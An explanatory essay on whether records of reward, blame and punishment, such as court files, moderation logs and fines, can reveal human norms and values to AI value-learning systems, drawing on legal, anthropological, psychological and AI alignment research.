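# Records of Reward, Blame and Punishment as Evidence of Human Norms and Values for AI

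## What sanctioning records are and what they might show

A sanction is a response that rewards or penalises conduct, from praise or a frown to a prison term. Many sanctions leave a trace. Courts file judgments, police forces keep arrest reports, online forums log the comments that moderators delete, and people pass on gossip in letters and messages. A sanctioning record is any such trace that a learner could use as data. These records matter to researchers in value learning, where an AI system infers what people want or approve of from evidence instead of having it specified in advance. An enormous number of records exist, but it is far less clear how much a machine could learn from them about human values.

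For example, a moderator on a forum for home cooks might delete a comment in which one member calls another an idiot. The forum's software would store the comment, the time, the moderator's name and the reason the moderator picked from a menu, "be civil". An AI system with thousands of such entries could probably learn to predict which comments moderators delete. It might also infer a norm against insults, where a norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and disapprove of breaking. It might further infer that civility is one of the members' values, meaning the things they care about or judge good. Finally, it might treat civility as a rule for its own conduct.

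### From a record to a value

That reasoning depends on four claims: the record is accurate, its sanctions reveal a norm the group enforces, the group's members endorse that norm, and an AI system should adopt it. Any of these can be false even if the ones before it are true.

The record may be wrong. The moderator may have meant to delete the reply underneath, or may have chosen "be civil" because it was the first option in the menu.

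Even an accurate log can be a poor guide to the rule behind the punishments it records. The moderator may delete insults from newcomers but leave those of old friends alone, so that the entries depend on who wrote a comment as much as on what it said. People often punish this way. *Social Sanctions in Response to Injunctive Norm Violations*, a review of psychological research by Douglas, Holley and colleagues, reports that bystanders sanction more readily when the offender belongs to a low-power or historically marginalised group, and that high-status people sanction partly to protect their own standing. Outgoing people step in more than shy ones, and each person is less likely to act when other bystanders are present.

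Now suppose the moderator is even-handed. The forum then has an enforced norm against insults, meaning that people who break it are sanctioned. But the members may enjoy rough banter and report insults only because each thinks the others mind. In that case the rule is not an endorsed norm, which is one that people privately support, whether or not anyone enforces it.

A rule that people sincerely agree on may still be a bad one for an AI system to adopt. Members of an extreme dieting forum might wholeheartedly agree that nobody may tell another member to see a doctor, and moderators might delete every comment that does so. The moderation log would accurately reflect the members' norm, but an AI system that adopted it would endanger anyone who mentioned fainting by not telling them to see a doctor.

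It also matters who did the punishing. Punishment by a third party, someone the offence did not harm, looks like better evidence of a shared rule than retaliation by a victim, who may only be angry about the loss. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that because third parties do most of the sanctioning, a community can also punish offences with no identifiable victim, such as those against gods, institutions or nature. But according to Douglas and colleagues, third parties punish less harshly than the people directly harmed, and are more likely to step in when they stand to gain from it. Some legal systems mix the two roles. In medieval Iceland, courts decided who was guilty but left the injured party to collect the fine, and a victim too weak to collect it could sell the claim to someone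 stronger. A log that omits the punisher's identity and stake in the matter therefore lacks information that would be useful to a learner.

### Why scholars have read norms off sanctions

Social scientists drew conclusions from sanctions long before anyone thought of using them to teach machines. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, wanted to compare the kinds of solidarity that hold societies together. Nobody can observe solidarity directly, so he used law as its visible index. According to Oregon State University's *Division of Labor, Introduction*, he sorted legal systems by whether their sanctions were repressive, making the offender suffer, or restitutive, restoring the previous state of affairs. He defined a crime as an act that offends strong and definite sentiments shared by all normal members of a society.

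If that is right, a penal code is a catalogue of shared morality, and whoever learns what a society enforces also learns what its members endorse. But this depends on how crime is defined, and a real penal code may contain offences that stir no strong feeling in anyone. Cotterrell (1977) explains that, for Durkheim, penal law in simple societies expresses a comprehensive moral code, whereas in societies with a developed division of labour the shared code tends to narrow to respect for the dignity of the individual. So even on a theory that strongly supports learning values from criminal records, the records of a modern country would cover only a small part of what its people value.

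Karl Llewellyn, a law professor, and E. Adamson Hoebel, an anthropologist, had a more practical reason for starting with punishment and dispute. Their book *The Cheyenne Way* (1941) reconstructed the law of the Cheyenne, a people of the North American plains. Pospisil (1973), in *E. Adamson Hoebel and the Anthropology of Law*, describes three methods they considered. They preferred to study "trouble-cases", the disputes in which somebody had to decide who was in the wrong, and called them "the safest main road into the discovery of law". The second method was to collect the rules that people state, but the Comanche stated no abstract rules and the Cheyenne stated few, and people may state a rule that nobody enforces. The third was to generalise from how people usually behave, but a habit is not yet a means of social control. Hoebel later added that however well a society codifies its rules,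 nobody can be certain what they require in a particular situation until a dispute has tested them.

They emphasized cases, but they thought the three routes depended on one another and that cases alone were not enough. Their own cases also show how much can depend on the quality of a record. Ellickson (1986) notes that the Cheyenne study rested on "memory cases", legends and tales that interpreters relayed.

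In *Order without Law*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson called the routine sanctioning of people caught breaking a rule the "best, and always sufficient, evidence that a rule is operative". His fieldwork on stray cattle in Shasta County, California, shows that official records can miss most of this evidence. He conducted 73 interviews, and all 28 of the landowners he interviewed could recall at least one invasion by someone else's livestock. Official files contained almost no sign of these incidents. The county's animal control office reported impounding a single animal between 1980 and 1982, and a man who had been district attorney for fourteen years could not remember one prosecution for cattle trespass on private land. None of the state courts indexed cases by subject, so Ellickson had to ask judges and clerks what they remembered and search the files for likely names. Neighbours dealt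 with offenders themselves, through gossip and sometimes by driving the stray animals somewhere distant and inconvenient. A system that learned only from the county's files would have wrongly concluded that residents did not object to cattle trespass.

Court reports can be more useful where judges defer to custom. Ellickson's *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (1989) examines the whaling industry of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, whose crews often disputed who owned a carcass. British whalers off Greenland followed a "fast-fish" rule, under which a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line joined them. Crews hunting the more dangerous sperm whale tended to give it to whoever had harpooned it first and was still in pursuit. Ellickson considered court reports the best source for these customs, especially where the two sides agreed on the custom and argued only about how it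 applied. One of his examples is *Swift v. Gifford*, an 1872 case about a whale taken in the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan.

The surviving trial transcripts and depositions make published judgments look like a weaker source. The court in *Swift* misunderstood what whalers did, and legal scholars soon took its opinion as proof of the fleet's practice. In *Heppingstone v. Mammen*, another Okhotsk dispute, the testimony of crew members and experts does not establish any norm. A published judgment is a lawyer's summary of a dispute, and a learner that had only the summary could not detect the confusion behind it.

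### Norms as expectations and attitudes

A rival tradition holds that sanctions are a symptom of norms and that the norms themselves lie in people's minds. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should. The threat of punishment may strengthen the second belief, but people can hold that belief without it. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue that a group has a norm when a significant share of its members hold the corresponding attitude, for instance that one must not jump a queue, and a significant share know that the others hold it.

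Many psychologists instead define norms by sanctions. Douglas and colleagues treat sanctions as the defining characteristic of an injunctive norm, which concerns what people should do, so a rule whose breach brings no punishment is not such a norm. The disagreement is partly about words, but it changes what a record can prove. A complete and accurate record of sanctions contains the norms if norms consist in sanctioning, but if they consist in attitudes, the record is circumstantial evidence that can suggest norms that don't exist or miss ones that do.

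A record of sanctions can miss norms that exist. If everybody obeys a rule, nobody is punished for breaking it, so the strongest norms in a society may leave the least evidence. Some of the pressure that keeps people in line is applied in private. *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, an article in law and economics, gives the example of a professor whose arrest for visiting a prostitute becomes public. None of his colleagues mentions it, and their silence, which no log would contain, makes him more ashamed.

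A record can also suggest that people believe in a rule when they do not. McAdams and Rasmusen (2005), in *Norms in Law and Economics*, reserve the word "norm" for regular behaviour that rests at least partly on people's sense of what is right, and call a regularity without such backing a "convention". In reply to Ellickson's test, they agree that punishment by third parties commonly reflects disapproval, but they use game theory to show that it need not, because punishing can itself be a convention that people keep up for self-interested reasons. Their point is theoretical and does not establish how often this happens. Still, it shows that "always sufficient" is too strong if an operative rule has to be one that people believe in. The objection does little to weaken Ellickson's criterion as a test of whether a group enforces a rule.

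### How the idea entered AI research

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, brought this line of thought into AI through contract law. Engineers direct many AI systems with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Designers cannot foresee every situation, so the function will leave out things people care about. Lawyers and economists know the same problem from contracts, which rarely cover every contingency.

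The paper's main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After its training, a vase appears in its path. The reward function doesn't cover vases, and the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it. She knows that her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, that her reputation would suffer, and that she would feel ashamed. Law and custom in effect add a term to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as common sense "about what actions society will sanction". They conjecture that any robust solution to aligning AI with human aims will need a system that can similarly predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count that against taking them.

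Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not want designers to install a list of norms, which they consider as hopeless as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds a broken vase, but the patients may mind very much if they believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish their programme from the more familiar one of learning preferences. A preference belongs to an individual, while what a community punishes emerges from many people dealing with one another, so no list of individual preferences would capture it. They do not test their argument with an experiment. It concerns the ability to read a community's pattern of norms "whatever its content", and leaves open whether a machine ought to obey the norms it reads.

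Part of the engineering problem has since become easier. Leibo and colleagues observe that a language model, a system trained to predict text, can already infer that a stray sweet wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a stray phone, and that a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. These models learn from writing full of people praising and blaming one another, but it is harder to establish whose reactions they have learned to predict.

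The same researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have given the fullest definition of a sanction in this literature, as part of a theory of how people recognise appropriate conduct. They define sanctions as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval, and they say much of a sanction's effect falls on people other than its target. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the theory, gives the example of telling a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend learns something about how a prime minister should act and may vote or criticise differently afterwards.

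The 2024 paper puts this formally. Imagine an actor who remembers someone performing an action *a*. Call the actor's memories *m*, and the present situation *o*. Now edit the memories so that, in at least one instance, somebody responded to *a* with a signal *s*, and call the edited memories *m′*. The actor is sensitive to *s* as a negative sanction if the edit makes *a* less likely, which in slightly simplified notation is

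p(*a* | *o*, *m′*) < p(*a* | *o*, *m*).

The inequality is reversed for approval. The formula contains no reward or penalty for the actor, who may only have heard about the episode. A behaviour counts as normative when a pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, provided that the pattern extends across a society of strangers and that people reproduce it because of precedent. The theory doesn't require private endorsement, so a learner relying on it alone can identify only enforced norms.

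This definition suits the use of records, since a system that reads a moderation log is also an onlooker. But it raises a difficulty that comes before any of the four claims, because convention determines what counts as a sanction. Leibo and colleagues describe how Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with an Inuit community in northern Canada, misunderstood repeated warnings about displaying emotion. Her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood that they disapproved. An AI system that mistook silence for indifference, or a polite reminder for small talk, would misread a written record in the same way, and the people who left the record could not correct the system with stronger sanctions.

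## How a norm can be inferred from punishment

A learner that has recognised a punishment still has to decide what it is evidence of. People readily make this inference from very little information. In *Crime Because Punishment?*, Bregant, Caruso and Shaw asked 91 adults to imagine a planet where aliens punish "blicking" but not "gomping", and told them nothing else about either act. 90% of them judged blicking more morally wrong, and 92% judged it more harmful. Another 88 adults heard only that the aliens dislike anyone who blicks, and 83% of them also thought blicking more wrong.

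Another group compared an act that the aliens punish without disliking the culprit with an act that they don't punish but dislike the culprit for. Participants split almost evenly on which act was more wrong, but 65% thought the punished act was more harmful. In a smaller follow-up, 63% thought the act that led to dislike was more disgusting. Court files and gossip may therefore carry different moral information, at least as people interpret them.

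Nobody gave these participants a reason to distrust the punishers, but people who watch a real punishment often have such a reason, and then they have to judge the punisher as well as the act.

### One punishment and ten

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the inference. Write *W* for "the act is wrong" and *p* for "the authority punished it". Then

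P(*W* | *p*) = P(*p* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*p*).

P(*W*) is the probability the observer gives to the act being wrong before seeing the punishment, and P(*W* | *p*) is the probability afterwards. It rises only if the authority was more likely to punish a wrong act than a harmless one. If a teacher gives the whole class detention every Friday regardless of behaviour, nobody can learn from the detention what any pupil did.

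Suppose an observer thinks an unfamiliar act is equally likely to be wrong or harmless, and the authority is equally likely to be just or unjust. A just authority punishes wrong acts 80% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time. An unjust authority punishes both 80% of the time. The four combinations of act and authority start out equally probable.

| Possibility | Chance of punishment | Belief at the start | After one punishment | After ten by the same authority |
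|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act, just authority | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Wrong act, unjust authority | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Harmless act, just authority | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | almost 0 |
| Harmless act, unjust authority | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

A wrong act has a 0.8 chance of punishment whoever is in charge. A harmless act has a 0.1 chance under a just authority and a 0.8 chance under an unjust one, which averages to 0.45. Seeing one punishment therefore raises the observer's belief that the act is wrong from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.45), or 0.64. It also lowers the observer's belief that the authority is just from 0.5 to 0.36, because unjust authorities punish more often.

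If the same authority punishes the act nine more times, the observer can almost rule out the possibility that the authority is just and the act harmless, since the authority would have had to make the same mistake ten times in a row. Ten punishments are equally probable under the other three possibilities, so each ends with a probability of about one third. The act is wrong in two of those three, so the observer's belief that it is wrong can't rise above about 0.67, however many more times that authority punishes it.

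A learner might wrongly assume that the ten punishments come from ten independent authorities, each with an even chance of being just. Each punishment would then multiply the odds that the act is wrong by 0.8 / 0.45, or about 1.78. Ten would multiply the odds by about 315, raising the learner's belief to 0.997. This calculation would be correct if there were ten such authorities, but the learner has counted punishments instead of punishers. That mistake is easy to make when a moderation log omits the moderators' names. Even names may not be enough, because ten moderators who take instructions from one owner are closer to one authority than to ten.

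The ten punishments leave little doubt that this authority punishes the act, so they are good evidence of an enforced norm. They are much weaker evidence that the community considers the act wrong.

The observer would learn more from seeing the authority hold back than from seeing it punish again. If the observer first sees the authority ignore an obviously harmless act, the belief that the authority is just rises to 0.82. A single punishment of the doubtful act then raises the belief that the act is wrong to 0.78, which is higher than it was after ten punishments alone. If the authority instead notices the doubtful act and does nothing, that belief falls from 0.5 to 0.27, a larger change than one punishment produces. A log of deleted comments contains none of this evidence, because it leaves out the comments that moderators read and let stand.

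### Judging the act and the punisher together

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) built a fuller model of this reasoning and tested it on people. They assume that observers have a rough idea of how an authority chooses a punishment, and work backwards from the choice to the reasons for it. Psychologists call this inverse planning.

In the observer's picture, the authority considers what each possible response *p* would mean for itself, for the target and for justice. Leaving out two scaling constants, the total value of a response to the authority is

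*U*(*p*) = *b* × *T*(*p*) + *j* × *J*(*p*) + *s* × *S*(*p*).

*T*(*p*) is the effect on the target, which is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. *S*(*p*) is the authority's own gain or loss. The weights are the authority's selfishness, *s*, and its concern for justice, *j*, which each run from 0 to 1, and its attitude to the target, *b*, which runs from −0.5 (wants to hurt the target) to 0.5 (wants to protect it).

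*J*(*p*) measures how proportionate the punishment is. Let *h*(*p*) be the harm done to the target minus the wrongness of the act, measured on a common scale. If the punishment is too lenient, *h* is negative and *J* = *h*. If it is too harsh, *h* is positive and *J* = −*γh*, where the constant *γ* sets the weight of excess harm relative to leniency. *J* reaches its maximum of zero when the harm equals the wrongness. A punishment is informative about the act because of this term, the only place where wrongness enters the authority's decision.

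The authority usually picks the response with the highest value, but not always. The model uses a common rule for noisy choice, called softmax:

P(*p*) ∝ exp(*β* × *U*(*p*)).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A response worth one unit more than another is e^*β* times as likely, so a large *β* describes an authority that nearly always takes its best option, while at *β* = 0 it chooses at random. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to the wrongness of the act, *w*, and all three weights at once:

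P(*w*, *b*, *j*, *s* | *p*) ∝ P(*p* | *w*, *b*, *j*, *s*) × P(*w*, *b*, *j*, *s*).

The observer weighs each combination of wrongness and motives by how plausible it seemed beforehand and how likely it would have made the observed response. Someone who is sure that the authority is fair will conclude from a harsh penalty that the act was serious, while someone who is sure that the act was harmless has to attribute the same penalty to the authority's spite or indifference to justice.

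### What the experiments found

Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three experiments with 1,254 American adults, using invented societies so that participants would have no prior opinions. In one story, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of daxing and the authority's motives on seven-point scales, before learning of any response and again for each of the three responses.

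The first experiment had 358 participants. When the researchers described the authority as caring about justice and disclosed nothing about the act, participants' ratings of wrongness were 1.28 points higher after a punishment than after no response. Harsh punishment raised the ratings about 0.6 points more than mild punishment did. The effect of punishing was 0.59 points smaller when the authority was described as not particularly concerned with justice. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment by such an authority "failed to communicate wrongness", but by their own estimate it still raised ratings by about 0.7 points, a little over half the original effect. Participants apparently thought that even a careless authority punishes wrong acts somewhat more often than harmless ones, unlike the unjust authority in the worked example.

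When the story made clear how wrong the act was, participants drew conclusions about the authority instead. Punishing a plainly harmful act raised ratings of the authority's concern for justice by 2.2 points compared with doing nothing, while punishing a harmless one lowered them by about 1.5.

The second experiment, with 535 participants, varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor. Participants who were unsure about the act learned more from an ally's punishment and from a competitor's leniency, because they expected neither. By the same logic, a moderator who deletes a friend's comment gives better evidence of a rule than one who deletes a rival's. In the third experiment, 361 participants read about authorities who gained or lost by punishing, and judged those who acted against their own interest less selfish. This experiment provides little evidence on whether a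 punisher's profit weakens the inference that an act was wrong, because participants already had firm views about the acts.

The model's constants were fitted only to the first experiment. In the other two, it predicted changes in belief about wrongness with an average correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for a simple regression on the harm done to the target. The model's correlation for selfishness was lower, at 0.65. These correlations compare the model with group averages, so they do not show that each participant reasons this way.

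Seeing more punishments did not always bring people to agreement. In a fourth experiment, participants watched an authority harshly punish daxing on four consecutive days. A group that already thought daxing was wrong and a group that trusted the authority ended up with similar beliefs. But when one group started out thinking daxing was wrong and the other thought it was harmless, they ended up two points apart on how wrong it was. They had also come to disagree, by about 1.7 points, on whether the authority was just.

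Similar disagreements arise over real offences. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), an earlier study with 100 participants, describes research on illegal music sharing. Young adults who had never shared files judged sharing more unethical when they learned of more severe sanctions. Those who had shared files judged it less unethical as the proposed sanctions grew more severe.

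This evidence shows how observers interpret punishment, but observers can be mistaken, and the model does not require their beliefs about the authority to be true. Real punishers may, for instance, choose a response partly for how it will make them look. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2022) puts that motive into a separate model. A learner that copied human observers perfectly would copy their errors as well as their good sense about suspicious punishers.

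### Norms that leave no punishments

Even a learner with an excellent model of punishers can only apply it where somebody has misbehaved. The number of punishments in a record is roughly

opportunities to break the rule × share of people who take them × share of breaches that someone detects and punishes.

If any factor is zero, so is the product, which is why a norm that everybody obeys can look like no norm at all. On the forum for home cooks, moderators may never have deleted a comment for publishing another member's address, because nobody dares to post one. They may also never have deleted a comment for praising margarine, because nobody minds. (The last factor may also differ between groups of people, which distorts police records in particular.)

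Norms that people obey probably often leave few punishments on record. The legal scholar Robert Cooter argued in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that a typical legal sanction is more than enough to deter most people. Radkani and colleagues point out that if fair punishment persuades people that an act is wrong, both breaches and punishments can become rarer over time. A fall in punishments could therefore mean that people have accepted the norm or that enforcers have lost interest. In Haifa, Israel, in the late 1990s, the fine for leaving a dog's droppings in the street was 360 shekels, nearly $100, but nobody enforced it, so an absence of fines would not have shown how dog owners behaved.

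Data on how often people perform an act, punished or not, would separate many of these cases. Such data would show, for example, that members praise margarine every week but never post addresses. But some acts are absent only because nobody wants to perform them, so the learner also needs evidence of temptation, such as what the same people do where the rule does not apply or after it lapses. Bregant and colleagues describe a study by Patricia Funk of five Swiss cantons that repealed compulsory voting. The fine for not voting had usually been a dollar or less, yet repeal lowered turnout by 6 to 10%, so the rule had influenced people more than the size of the fine would suggest.

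### Fines that work as prices

A record with many penalties can also mislead because some of them are really prices. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of Cooter's article in the magazine *Regulation*, distinguishes prices from sanctions. Cooter uses "sanction" more narrowly than usual, to mean a penalty for doing what is forbidden, whereas a price is money that someone must pay for doing what is permitted. A driver who pays a speeding fine has done something wrong, unlike one who pays a road toll, but the two payments may look alike in a bank statement.

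Cooter offers some ways of telling prices from sanctions. A price usually rises with the harm done, regardless of the person's state of mind. A sanction usually depends on state of mind, so that deliberate harm is punished more heavily than accidental harm, and it need not rise with the amount of harm. A sanction also jumps at the line between permitted and forbidden conduct, whereas a price rises gradually with the amount of the activity. On this view, damages under strict liability, which a defendant pays however careful they were, are a price, but damages for negligence are a sanction. A learner that treated every award of damages as a condemnation would wrongly infer that the law prohibits conduct it allows people to pay for.

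*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who came ten or more minutes late. Late pick-ups at these centres rose from an average of about 8 a week to about 16. The centres withdrew the fine at the start of week 17, and the average over the last four weeks was about 19. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 to 8.

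Gneezy and Rustichini explain this with the idea of an incomplete contract, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later applied to AI. The parents' contract specified a closing time but no consequence for missing it. Parents could imagine that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as excluding their child. The fine led them to think that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they remembered this after it was withdrawn. Bregant and colleagues describe a change from an obligation to a transaction, in which parents bought extra care. We cannot tell from counts of late arrivals which explanation is correct.

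Either way, the centres' accounts would have misled a system that learned from them, because the fines did not track lateness. The system would have found no fines in the first four weeks, when parents were most punctual, many in the next twelve, when they were late about twice as often, and none in the last four, when lateness was at its highest. The owners also added the fines to the monthly fees. Cooter's tests would not have fully settled whether the fine was a price or a sanction, because the charge was the same for a delay of ten minutes or an hour, which makes it look more like a sanction. It would be more useful to know whether late parents apologised, whether staff accepted a good excuse, and whether a parent who was late every day faced anything worse than a larger bill.

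It is unclear how often fines have this effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) adapted the study into a survey and found instead that fines reduced the lateness respondents expected of themselves, an effect that disappeared when the fines were removed. They also found little sign that fines displaced social motives. But they recruited people online to imagine a day-care centre, whereas the parents in Haifa actually left teachers waiting. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves doubt that anyone would come late if the fine were very large.

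### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal motives

A learner with a complete record, including every unpunished act and with every price labelled as a price, could predict exactly what the enforcers would punish. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the learner still could not infer from the enforcers' behaviour alone what they want.

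Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. (Here *p* no longer stands for a punishment.) The person's policy *π* is what they do in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The learner knows *π* and has to recover *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*.

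A moderator who deletes insults might hate them and act sensibly on that feeling. Another possibility is that the moderator wants nothing and deletes insults purely from habit, or loves insults but does the opposite of what would be satisfying. All three explanations fit every deletion, past and future, so more records of deletions cannot show which is correct.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the perverse moderator. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both what a person wants and how they act on it leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so the perverse moderator is about as simple as the sensible one. Explanations like pure habit are among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people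 would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

The same reversal works on the softmax rule, since exp(*β* × *U*) equals exp((−*β*) × (−*U*)). An authority that mostly chooses what it values and one that mostly chooses what it detests can therefore produce identical records. Radkani and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that authorities tend to choose what they value and that their concern for justice never falls below zero. These assumptions are sensible, but they prevent observers in the model from concluding that an authority likes to punish good conduct, so a punishment can never persuade them that the punished act was right. Radkani and colleagues acknowledge that predicting such a backlash would require observers who suspect the authority of liking to punish good conduct.

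This result is mainly a problem for a value learner when it infers that people endorse a norm because they enforce it. The learner can still predict which acts will be punished, but to infer what the punishers care about, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably. Speaking is also behaviour, so asking the moderator for reasons is useful only if the learner assumes that people mostly mean what they say.

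Armstrong and Mindermann see some hope of finding such assumptions. People constantly judge one another's motives and lapses, and they often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions a learner could adopt. If the members of the cooking forum agree that a moderator deleted a comment in a fit of temper, for example, a learner could give that deletion less weight. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An AI system that took its assumptions about human motives from one country could therefore misjudge why people in another country punish.

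## Whether punishment follows people's judgements of wrongness

Radkani and colleagues showed that observers expect a fair authority to fit the penalty to the wrongness of the act, but real punishers may behave differently. If people punish what they privately judge wrong, they probably also endorse the norms they enforce. Penalties in written laws follow people's judgements of wrongness fairly closely, but individuals' everyday reactions follow them much less closely.

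### Penalties in written laws

The strongest evidence that penalties follow moral judgement comes from people who rated offences in laws they had probably never heard of. *The origins of criminal law* (2020), by the psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick, used offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code some 3,800 years old; the Tang Code, a Chinese code some 1,400 years old; and Pennsylvania's present-day criminal code. The participants came from the United States and India and saw the offences without the penalties, according to the University of Central Florida's *New study offers clues to origin of laws*.

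Sznycer and Patrick describe the study in *Intuitions about justice are a consistent part of human nature*, published in The Conversation. The Eshnunna offences included biting out a man's eye, seizing a boat by fraud, and failing to restrain an aggressive ox that then killed a slave. Some participants imagined they were lawmakers and set a fine for each offence, while others set prison terms. The analysis left out anyone who had attended law school. Offences that participants thought more serious tended to carry heavier penalties in the code, and Sznycer and Patrick call the match substantial but not perfect.

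Earlier research had found similar agreement between modern people and modern laws, but people who grow up under a legal system may absorb its scale of penalties. Familiarity can hardly explain why an American student would agree with the laws of ancient Eshnunna. Sznycer and Patrick conclude that lawmakers and laypeople draw on the same intuitions about justice.

This is encouraging for a value learner, but agreement on average can hide serious disagreement about particular offences. Sznycer and Patrick give an example in *Hammurabi in the genome*. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave faced a year of penal servitude, or could pay 20 copper chin instead. The penalty for beating someone to death in a brawl was strangulation or 120 copper chin. Modern participants thought that killing the slave was very serious. A learner trained on the whole code would rank most offences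 much as they did, but would infer that killing the slave was about a sixth as bad as killing someone in a brawl.

The study also provides little evidence about whether the people who lived under these codes endorsed them, since the raters were modern. The codes contain the penalties that lawmakers prescribed, which may differ from the penalties imposed, so they are not sanctioning records in the strict sense. Sznycer and Patrick also had to exclude codes that mixed penalties such as exile and burning, because these have no common scale. A learner would face the same difficulty with most real records.

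Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025), in *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions*, extended the method to injuries. They asked 614 people in the United States and India about the loss of more than thirty body parts and functions. Different groups answered different questions, such as how hard life would be without the part, how angry they would be with an acquaintance whose recklessness caused the loss, and how much a worker should receive for it. Wee and colleagues compared the answers with two medieval codes, from Kent and the island of Gotland, and with modern workers' compensation laws from Indiana, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The compensation that American participants proposed correlated at 0.86 with the amounts in Indiana law, and the compensation that Indian participants proposed correlated at 0.82. The correlations for the other codes were also positive.

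People separated by many centuries evidently agree about harm, such as how much worse it is to lose an eye than a toe. Workers' compensation pays for accidents even when nobody did anything wrong, so in Cooter's terms these amounts are closer to prices than to sanctions. Much of the agreement between laypeople and ancient criminal codes may also be about how much damage an offence does.

Informal sanctions also follow judgements of wrongness, at least when people say which sanctions would be fitting. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) asked a convenience sample of 22,863 students and non-students to rate a breach of a cooperative norm and several kinds of unusual social behaviour, and then to rate possible responses. In every society, the less appropriate people found the behaviour, the more appropriate they found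 confrontation, ostracism and gossip. However, people risk nothing by giving such ratings, and someone who thinks a rebuke would be fitting may still say nothing.

### Where wrongness and punishment part

People can judge two acts equally wrong and still want to punish one of them more. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) illustrates this with two friends who drink at the same bar, drive home drunk and lose control on icy roads. Only by luck does one hit a tree while the other kills a young girl. In Massachusetts at the time, the first driver could expect a $250 fine and the second two and a half to fifteen years in prison.

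Cushman tested how far ordinary people's judgements follow this pattern. Visitors to a research website read short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. In the harmless versions, the partner happened to let go. Each group of 160 participants answered a single question about the stories. The table shows the share of the variation in their average answers that each factor explained. Combinations of factors and error account for the rest.

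| Question | What the person believed | What the person wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the person be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Harm made almost no difference to judgements of wrongness, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. The actor's beliefs and desires still explained about two thirds of the variation in punishment, so penalties remain informative about wrongness. But because penalties also depend on harm, a learner that treats them as a pure measure of wrongness will make predictable mistakes, such as judging an act more wrong because it caused harm.

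Suppose two members of the cooking forum post the same careless advice about bottling beans at home. Nobody follows the first member's recipe, and a moderator adds a mild warning. A reader follows the second member's recipe and ends up in hospital, and the moderator bans the second member. A learner trained only on the posts and penalties would attribute the harsher penalty to some difference in wording. If the log also contained the outcome, the learner could compare many equally careless posts, estimate how much harm adds to the penalty, and subtract it. Cushman's first two experiments suggest that this might work, because in them harm added about as much to blame and punishment whatever the person had believed or wanted.

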